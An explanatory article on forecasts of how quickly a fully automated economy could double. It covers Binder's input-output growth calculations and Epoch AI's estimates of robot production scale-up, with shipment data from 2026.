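Binder's other answer is that firms and states would buy productive capacity to compete. In a fast-growing machine economy, most output is machinery, materials and factories, and the main customers are other producers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries that start out equal, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvests everything. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

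This reply is stronger for states than for firms. A firm that builds factories to supply other factories still needs demand for the final product, and investors may stop paying if they doubt that demand will come. A government that fears a rival may keep building for military reasons, whatever consumers want. Shulman considers military competition the strongest pressure for growth, but he also thinks the great powers could slow it considerably by agreement.

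Growth could be fast even if owners did not reinvest everything. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services left for people to consume.

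## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year using the production methods of 2017. With methods better suited to machines than to people, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He derives both figures from official accounts of what American industries buy and own.

### Input-output tables

An *input-output table* is a grid of purchases, with a column for each industry and a row for each product. Each entry gives the dollars of that product the industry uses up per dollar of its own output. The column for aircraft makers has an entry for aluminium, and the column for aluminium smelters has entries for ore and electricity. By following the entries from one column to the next, an economist can work out how much more electricity a country needs to build more aircraft, including the electricity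 used to make the aluminium.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder notes that his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used his tables to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Today the Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables. The work takes years, so the latest set covers 2017.

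Purchases alone do not show how fast an industry can expand. A power company buys little machinery in a normal year, but it needs an expensive plant before it can sell any electricity. Binder therefore combines the table with official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent. He also adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, which private firms depend on but do not own. This raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

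### The von Neumann growth rate

The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. Von Neumann imagined a closed economy with a fixed list of production recipes, where the only choice is how much to use each recipe. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the problem as finding the largest growth factor for which the total output of every good is at least the total input of that good multiplied by the factor. If the largest factor is below one, the economy can only shrink.

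In a steadily growing economy, the output left after replacing used-up inputs and worn-out equipment must equal the growth rate times the capital that production needs.

An economy with only two products, machines and energy, shows how this works. The recipes are:

| Needed per dollar of output | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Energy used up | $0.10 | $0.10 |
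| Machines held as capital | $0.50 | $2.00 |

A tenth of the capital wears out each year. The growth rate follows in four steps:

1. Nobody stores energy as capital, so the economy should produce only as much as it uses. Each dollar of energy output requires 10 cents of energy, which leaves 90 cents. That is enough to make nine dollars of machines, so the right mix is $9 of machines to $1 of energy.
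2. Producing this mix uses up $2.70 of machines in the machine industry and $0.10 in the energy industry. Of the $9 of machines, $6.20 remains.
3. The two industries hold $4.50 and $2.00 of machines as capital, or $6.50 together. Replacing a tenth of this costs $0.65 and leaves $5.55 for expansion.
4. The growth rate is 5.55/6.50, or about 0.85 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months.

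If each dollar of energy output requires $4 of capital instead of $2, the two industries hold $8.50 of machines, wear takes $0.85, and $5.35 remains for expansion. Growth falls to about 0.63 a year, and doubling takes about 13 months. Energy is only a tenth of output in both cases, but doubling the capital it requires cuts growth by a quarter. An industry that needs a lot of capital can therefore slow the whole economy even if its sales are small.

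With hundreds of products, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of outputs, *A* holds the inputs used up per dollar of output, *D* covers the replacement of worn-out capital, and *B* is the capital each industry must own. A standard theorem about matrices guarantees that one growth rate *g* corresponds to a mix of outputs in which every industry has positive output, and this is the fastest steady rate.

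An economy with a different mix cannot immediately grow this fast. In the example, extra energy would be wasted because there would be too few machines to use it. But turnpike theorems show that the best long-term plan is to move to the fastest-growing mix and stay near it most of the time, much as a driver on a long journey heads for the motorway. Today's economy is far from that mix because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

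### The estimate from American data

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 industries. He first assumes that labour costs nothing, then adds the cost of the machines that would replace it. Two extra industries supply these machines, one that builds robot bodies and one that sells computing.

A $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time employees who earn $70,000 each. An industry therefore needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it pays manual workers in a year. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also takes about 5 cents' worth of data-centre equipment per dollar of annual pay. Binder had no figures for a mature robot industry, so he blended the recipes for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumed that robot factories need as much capital as car factories.

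The doubling time also depends on how much of the week plants run. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with no limits on working hours but with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. Binder calls this emergency utilisation. His theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week, with no stops. He expects robot factories to fall between the two, since robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but equipment would still need to cool.

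The table shows the growth rate per year as he adds each cost to the calculation.

| Added to the calculation | Current operation | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled capital needs in mining and fuel extraction | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays before new capital starts work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
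| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, a fully automated economy would double in about a year and a half if plants ran as hard as they do now, in about 14 months at emergency utilisation, and in about nine months if plants ran 168 hours a week. Depletion of ores and fuels would slow growth modestly, and giving up fossil fuels would slow it more.

These figures assume that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it runs. If wear increased in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. Neither correction changes the overall result much.

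Robots and computing take up only a small share of the effort in this calculation. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5 percent of output to 20 percent and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent, while robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent.

To test the cost assumptions, Binder made robot bodies ten times as expensive and assumed that replacing a worker would take ten times as much computing. Without accounting for depletion and delays, growth at emergency utilisation fell from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the doubling time rose from about 10 to 18 months. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. That understates a drop of about 40 percent, though the economy would still grow far faster than any does today.

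Computing costs could be more than ten times higher, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Commenting as djbinder, Binder agreed that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably. Industries would then need about $50 worth of data-centre equipment, instead of 5 cents' worth, to replace each dollar of annual pay. He expects any such period to be short because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

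The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using tables with only 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. Among the other 16, growth ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, so doubling times ranged from one year to 1.8 years. These countries use similar technology, so the comparison tests the data more than the method. China is missing because Binder could not find reliable figures for it.

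### Construction lags

A *construction lag* is the time between committing resources to new equipment or buildings and getting output from them. In a slow economy with 5 percent interest, a two-year lag adds only about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that spend two years on a building site miss more than two doublings.

For an economy with a single product, a simple equation gives the effect:

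*g* = *r* × *e*^(−*g* × lag)

Here *r* is the growth rate without the delay and *g* is the growth rate with it. The machines that start work today come from the output of one lag ago, when the economy was *e*^(−*g* × lag) times its current size. Since *g* appears on both sides of the equation, finding it takes trial and error or a computer.

If *r* is 0.8 and the lag is one year, the growth rate *g* is 0.49, because *e*^(−0.49) is about 0.61 and 0.8 × 0.61 is about 0.49. The lag raises the doubling time from about 10 months to 17. The growth rate would be 0.59 with a six-month lag and 0.38 with a two-year lag.

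Delays therefore slow growth without stopping it, and they matter more as the economy grows faster. With a one-year lag, doubling *r* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises actual growth only from 0.49 to 0.75. Past some point, finishing factories sooner raises growth more than building them with less material.

In the full calculation, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If buildings took about four years to complete, making the average wait two years, growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.48 a year instead of 0.66, leaving depletion aside, and the economy would still double every 17 months.

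### Consumption

The von Neumann rate assumes that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. To estimate how much they would consume, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs enjoyment now against enjoyment later. The result depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, postponing consumption is attractive because a short wait gives people much more to consume. Economists' usual estimates of this decline imply that an automated economy would reinvest between half and nearly all of its surplus.

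A high risk of war or another catastrophe would reduce investment, since people would have less reason to put off consumption for a future they might not see. In Binder's illustration, consumption lowers growth to 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation and 0.57 at 168 hours a week, giving doubling times of about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

Such a model describes what a patient planner would choose, and real owners and governments may choose differently. If they consumed four-fifths of the surplus left after wear, the economy would take five to six years to double at emergency utilisation. That would still be several times faster than today's growth, but much slower than the headline figure.

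### Production methods for an economy without workers

The estimate of about one year assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods but replaces its workers with machines. But firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder asks in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* how fast the economy could grow if industries switched to other existing methods.

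He first replaces his two average delays with separate ones for each industry. He assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory and administrative waiting and that builders match the fastest speeds anyone has achieved. Some steps, such as setting concrete and curing furnace linings, still take a fixed time. These changes give a growth rate of 0.68 a year at emergency utilisation, before depletion.

The simplest change is to stop buying things that only human workers need. Mining companies would no longer need canteens, payroll departments or most office buildings, and excavators would not need a driver's cab. These savings raise growth to 0.88 a year.

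Three further changes would add to this:

- **Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, plants near the top produce about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects such things as location, pricing and errors in the data.
- **Equipment that wears out sooner.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's work comes when it is a negligible part of the total. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would free resources for faster expansion.
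- **More labour and less machinery.** Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the wages they replace. At that price, it makes sense to assign more robot workers to a task and build less specialised equipment for it.

Together with the savings on human needs, these changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

Binder made another estimate of the gain from labour-heavy methods by looking at how Americans used to make things. The Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. For decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also meant that each ton of steel required more capital. If labour is free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can support faster growth than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

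The economy of 1947 had no method for making robots or computer chips, so Binder modelled the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands that trade with each other. Each island uses only the methods of its own year, and the 2017 island supplies all the robots and computing. The islands can trade only goods that have stayed similar enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. Binder found 97 such goods among the 398. A computer program then chose the combination of methods that allowed the fastest growth.

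| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 recipes without the needs of human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with all three further changes | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Old and new recipes for the most comparable goods, without the needs of human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old and new recipes for all 97 goods, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

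From these results, Binder takes a central range for the growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new recipes. As before, consumption would lengthen the doubling time, in this case to roughly seven to fifteen months.

Binder is most confident in the gains from removing what only human workers need, and less confident in those from management, short-lived equipment and the switch to more labour. The AI model Claude estimated how far designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, without measurements to support its estimates. The figures for replacing machinery with labour come from studies of small wage changes, but Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90 percent in the cost of labour. He warns against taking those numbers too seriously.

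The historical comparison better supports labour-heavy methods, because factories actually operated that way. It becomes weaker as it covers more goods. Electricity can be compared in kilowatt-hours, but many kinds of machinery have to be compared by their inflation-adjusted sales, and a machine tool from 1987 is not the same product as one from 2017. The result for the most comparable goods, a doubling in about seven months, is therefore more credible than the five-month figure.

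### Comparison with earlier models

Trammell and Korinek show that when machines can fully replace workers, growth depends mainly on how many machines a machine can build in a year. They do not estimate that number. Binder's main contribution is to calculate it from data on a whole network of industries.

Binder describes his estimate of a one-year doubling time as consistent with several earlier estimates, but these provide little independent support. Hanson's 18-month estimate depends on falling computer prices, whereas Binder holds technology constant. Forethought's estimate of about a year relies partly on figures for American manufacturers that overlap with Binder's data.

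Hanson needed falling prices because he assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. This assumption allows for inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land. Trammell and Korinek examined a milder version of this problem, noting that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If resources in fixed supply account for 5 percent of production, growth cannot continue indefinitely without new technology. With steady technical progress, full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, for example, annual growth would rise from about 1.5 to 20 percent, and the economy would double every three and a half years.

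But an economy would take a long time to slow to that rate. In their formula, a thousandfold increase in machinery reduces the output of each machine by only about 30 percent. An economy that began by doubling every year could therefore double ten times before the shortage of land and other resources slowed its growth by a third. If resources mattered as much as Hanson assumed, the slowdown would come much sooner.

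### Limits of the method

Growth depends on physical quantities such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours, but input-output tables that record dollars can still be used to calculate it. If the price of energy doubles in the two-product example, a dollar of machines now uses 20 cents of energy, while a dollar of energy uses only 5 cents of machines and requires $1 of capital instead of $2. The calculated growth rate is still 0.85 because the physical inputs needed to make each product haven't changed.

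Prices distort the result when one industry makes very different products. A dollar spent on electronics might buy simple sensors or advanced processors, which need different factories, but the table contains only the average. The capital data are coarser still, covering about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output, so a chip plant gets the same figure as the rest of electronics manufacturing.

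Averages of this kind can hide a bottleneck. Writing as djbinder, he acknowledged that figures for a larger industry might not reveal a shortage of chip-making capacity within it. But he doubted that chips would limit growth, because they make up a small part of the capital the economy needs and a growing economy can compensate for long waits by expanding the industry. A reader replied that more spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly.

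Coarse data can make growth look slower as well as faster. Binder's estimate of the US growth rate was 0.54 a year with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398, because the smaller table averaged slow-growing and fast-growing industries together. But both tables are too coarse to show whether one specialised machine or material would hold back everything else.

A related problem is that Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so his calculation assumes that imported goods are made the same way as similar American goods. This is reasonable for ordinary steel or machinery, and the results for other countries support it. It is less reliable for products that the United States imports because few countries can make them.

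Fixed recipes can make the growth estimate too low because they rule out replacing a scarce material with a plentiful one. They can also make it too high because they leave out the difficulties of very rapid expansion. The tables describe plants with experienced staff and established suppliers, and a new plant usually takes time to perform as well. Binder allows for some of this with start-up delays for industries such as chip-making and metal refining, but assumes that the plants then perform as well as existing ones.

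Binder calls his one-year figure conservative because it includes no new technology, but it is optimistic about coordination. It uses the Von Neumann rate, the fastest growth that a given set of recipes allows, which an economy reaches only if every industry expands in exactly the right proportion. If competing firms misjudged demand or governments blocked some exports, some industries would face shortages and others would have idle plants. Better technology might outweigh these losses, but the tables cannot show by how much.

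Binder's largest assumption is full automation. All the industries in the 2017 tables employed people, and he replaces all of those workers with robots and computing. Only the industries that produce physical goods affect his result, so people could still work as singers or childminders without changing it. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines produce all new machines but consumer goods still require human workers. If machines contribute a third of the value of consumer goods, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If the stock of machines doubled every year, consumption would then double every three years. If workers are harder to replace than this case assumes, consumption grows even more slowly.

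Human tasks inside mining, construction or manufacturing would limit growth, because the machine economy could not expand without more people to do them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the usual forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen. Binder accepts that those predictions may be right, but thinks the disagreement is about technology rather than economics.

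## How long would the build-up from today's economy take?

An economy that could double every year at full speed would need several years to reach that speed. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again. The start is slow because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Facilities built for consumer services, such as restaurants, can't be used to make steel or machine tools.

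The first years would probably look like an investment boom. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Owners would restart idle factories, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a model that has only two parts. One is today's economy, which stays the same size and produces *Y* dollars of output a year. The other is a new automated sector, which starts from nothing. Investors give the new sector a share *s* of today's output each year. It also reinvests everything it makes, which by itself would make its capital, *K*, grow at the rate *g*. Together these give:

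yearly increase in *K* = *gK* + *sY*

After *t* years, the sector's capital is:

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* equals *kY*. Putting *kY* into the equation and solving for the time gives:

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit for *s*. Private investment in the United States is about 18 percent of output, and about 13 percent of output is spent on physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. He finds that the economy doubles in about five years at that share and in about twelve years at 0.1 percent.

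Setting *g* to 0.6 and *k* to 3, roughly the US values, comes close to both results. The table also shows what happens if the automated sector grows half as fast.

| Share of today's output invested | Years to double, *g* = 0.6 | Years to double, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

The investment share matters little because the sector compounds. With half the funding, the sector is half as large at every date, so it needs about one extra doubling to reach a given size. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, that takes 14 months. Cutting the share from 13 percent to 0.1 percent, a factor of 130, adds only about seven doublings, or eight years. The growth rate matters more because it determines how long every doubling takes.

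A few determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without the support of the whole economy, though they would have to wait longer. But the formula overstates how fast a very small sector would grow, because it assumes growth at the full rate from the first dollar. A small group of robot factories would still have to buy its chips and steel from outside.

### The build-up industry by industry

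The formula also treats all output as interchangeable, as if investors could turn any 13 percent of the economy into robot factories. Binder's detailed model drops this assumption and divides the American economy into 71 industries, each with limited capacity. The version with 398 industries made the calculation too slow. A computer program chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries at the largest possible size. Throughout, the economy must keep supplying everything that people consume today, and foreign trade must stay unchanged.

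Industries grow at different speeds in Binder's model. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities (electricity, gas and water) are the slowest of the four main industries he tracks. They are already a large part of the economy, so the rest of the economy has less spare capacity to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of capital. Because every other industry needs energy, he uses the output of utilities to measure the size of the whole economy.

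The table shows how long utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their present output if new plant starts work immediately.

| Assumptions | Two times | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operation | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at Binder's estimated cost, current operation | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

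At emergency utilisation, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, close to the one-year doubling time for steady growth in this version of the model. By then the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix. The cost of robots barely affects these times, but running existing plants for longer hours shortens the first doubling by almost two years.

Tearing down what the economy no longer needs would save very little time. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder let the program demolish these assets and reuse their components in new plants. Even assuming an unrealistically high recovery rate, the first doubling of utilities came only a few months sooner. People still use most of these assets, so the program cannot scrap them without lowering living standards,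 and a house contains little that a factory can use. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, because these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption.

### Delays and saving

New plant takes time to start producing, and people would want to consume some of the growing output. The next table includes both effects and assumes emergency utilisation. Each entry gives the time for utilities to double, then the additional time for them to double again.

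| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 + 1.4 years | 4.1 + 1.9 years | 5.6 + 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 + 1.9 years | 4.3 + 2.3 years | 5.8 + 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 + 2.8 years | 5.3 + 3.2 years | 6.7 + more than 3.3 years |

Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, assuming that robots build around the clock and match today's fastest projects. The first doubling then takes roughly four to five years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not help, because the industries that make machinery and buildings cannot expand any faster. Saving less slows later growth more than early growth. With a 30 percent saving rate and a half-year delay, the second doubling still takes more than three years, which is fast by today's standards but far slower than doubling every year.

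In this model, consumption can rise only after about a year of building capacity, because several industries already sell their entire surplus to consumers and have nothing left for expansion.

Binder points out two simplifications in the model, one that makes the build-up look too fast and one that makes it look too slow. The model assumes that investors act immediately and robots already know how to build quickly, as in a mature automated economy. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated building sites would be slower. The model also starts from the economy of 2017, but by the time machines can do all physical work, firms will probably have moved a good deal of production towards machinery and automation. Binder leaves out Forethought's earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, and this stage would also give the build-up a larger base.

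He does not estimate the size of either effect, so four to five years is best read as the time the build-up would take if full automation arrived suddenly. The estimate also covers only the United States. China, which already makes far more robots, might start from a mix closer to the one rapid growth requires.

### How fast robot output has grown

Binder's averages cannot show whether robot makers could get enough of a particular part. Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at factories and parts directly in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They examined how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

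They began with output in 2025 and its recent growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, makers would produce about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust this projection. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for quadruped robots is more reliable, since companies buy them for inspection and security work. Robotic arms show that growth can level off once an industry matures, although China's factories brought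 a new wave of growth in the 2010s.

### What wars did to production

A robot that could replace a manual worker would cause a surge in demand, so Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges. For each product, they compared the factor by which output grew per year before and after the surge. The last column divides the factor after the surge by the factor before it.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
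|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

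From the cases they consider most comparable, they conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For wheeled robots, for example, that factor is now about 1.22. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives about 1.7, which is a doubling every 15 to 16 months. They estimate doubling times after a shock of 10 to 16 months for robot arms, drones and wheeled robots generally, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

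The range depends on which cases count as comparable. Rubber lies far above the range and Ukrainian-style drones slightly below it. Rubber started from almost nothing, as humanoids do, but even with government money and wartime urgency the industry took four years to build. The wartime comparisons may overstate how fast robot production could grow, because governments could order car factories to make tanks and no robot company can do that. They may also understate it, because a machine that replaced manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table and might attract far more capital.

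Denain and Rivière applied these ratios to a scenario in which the surge starts at the end of 2027. They assumed that by then humanoid robot production would be about 200,000 a year and its growth would have slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime growth would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and parts

That range doesn't account for the time it takes to build a robot factory. In China, construction usually takes 10 to 12 months and could take 6 to 9 if cost were not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but converting an existing one is quicker. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

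The number of factories needed is large but not extraordinary. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. They base the floor space on a factory that belongs to Agility, an American robot maker. The factory has a target of 10,000 robots a year and now makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume it would reach 60 percent of the target, or 6,000 a year. That is at least twelve times its current output, but the number of robots per square foot would be close to the number of vehicles per square foot that car plants produce.

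Parts are a tighter limit. The table shows how many robots the world's current output of each part could supply if no other industry used any of it.

| Part | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | — |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors, which measure twisting force | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
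| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | — |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer lowers the speed and raises the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as the hips. Manufacturers make about 3 million of them a year, and each humanoid in the study uses six, which gives the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, with 2 million made each year and four in each robot. Cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that even a hundredfold rise in robot output would not exhaust the supply.

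The robot in this calculation has simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Current supply would then be enough for fewer than 200,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière doubt that early buyers would need such hands, since grippers are often enough for warehouse work and light assembly.

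Reducer output can also grow. Reducers require micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision of chips, and their makers do not need clean rooms. Existing plans would raise output to about four times its present level by 2030. Denain and Rivière think 10 to 30 times the present level is plausible after a surge in demand, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Much of 2028 would go on building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. By that date, they expect output could reach the following yearly rates:

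| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if nearly everything goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The comparison with wartime tanks and aircraft gave 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures are more convincing because they account for the time it takes to get factories and reducers, which the wartime comparison can reflect only indirectly.

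The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people underestimate the work of scaling up a technology. He argues that making it work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that supply chains and customer support do not grow by themselves. He gives no growth rate, but his point applies to the step from a few hundred robots per factory to thousands.

### Where the two estimates agree

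Binder used Epoch AI's figures to check his own. At emergency utilisation, his model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. These figures count robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output, but adding up the yearly output allows a rough comparison. If humanoid output grows at a steady rate from 200,000 to 7.5 million a year over three years, then doubles in the fourth, makers would have built about 6 million robots by the end of the third year and about 17 million by the end of the fourth.

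The two figures match less closely than they seem to, because Binder's 20 million robots would all be in the United States, while the 17 million would be spread across the world. Binder's model also tracks the value of robots rather than their number, so his count depends on a price of $30,000 per robot.

The two studies also make different assumptions. Binder assumes full automation, with a planner directing all investment. Denain and Rivière assume that capable robots are in demand but that human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They deliberately leave out robots that build robots. Including such robots would shorten their estimates, though they think the effect would begin only after the first few waves of production, when enough capable robots would be at work.

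The two studies disagree less about speed than about what would be scarce. In Binder's model, robots are a small expense, and power stations and raw materials limit growth. Denain and Rivière do not consider whether there would be enough electricity for the new robots' work, and Binder's 71 industries are too broad to reveal a shortage of gearboxes. Each study could therefore be right about its own bottleneck. Factories and gearboxes would limit robot production for two or three years, while utilities would need four or five years to double, so the shortage of robots would probably end first, unless dexterous hands turned out to be essential.

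### Output since April 2026

Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly since Epoch AI published its study. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year. The market research firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

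If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. That would be a doubling time of about seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend. The third-quarter pace is equivalent to 64,000 robots a year. To reach the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, output has to double about every ten months, so their starting point looks reasonable.

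Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) quotes one research firm's count of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports another Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000. The highest count is about twice the lowest. Shipments double in less than a year at present growth rates, so the choice of count changes the date of any later milestone by less than that.

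The reason for doubting the trend still applies. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing received 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots.

Ordinary market forecasts, which assume no sudden surge in demand, are far lower than Epoch AI's range. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which means the number would double every year from 16,000 in 2025. Even the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable is three to six times IDC's forecast, so their range is not a reliable forecast for 2030 unless robots become much more useful soon.

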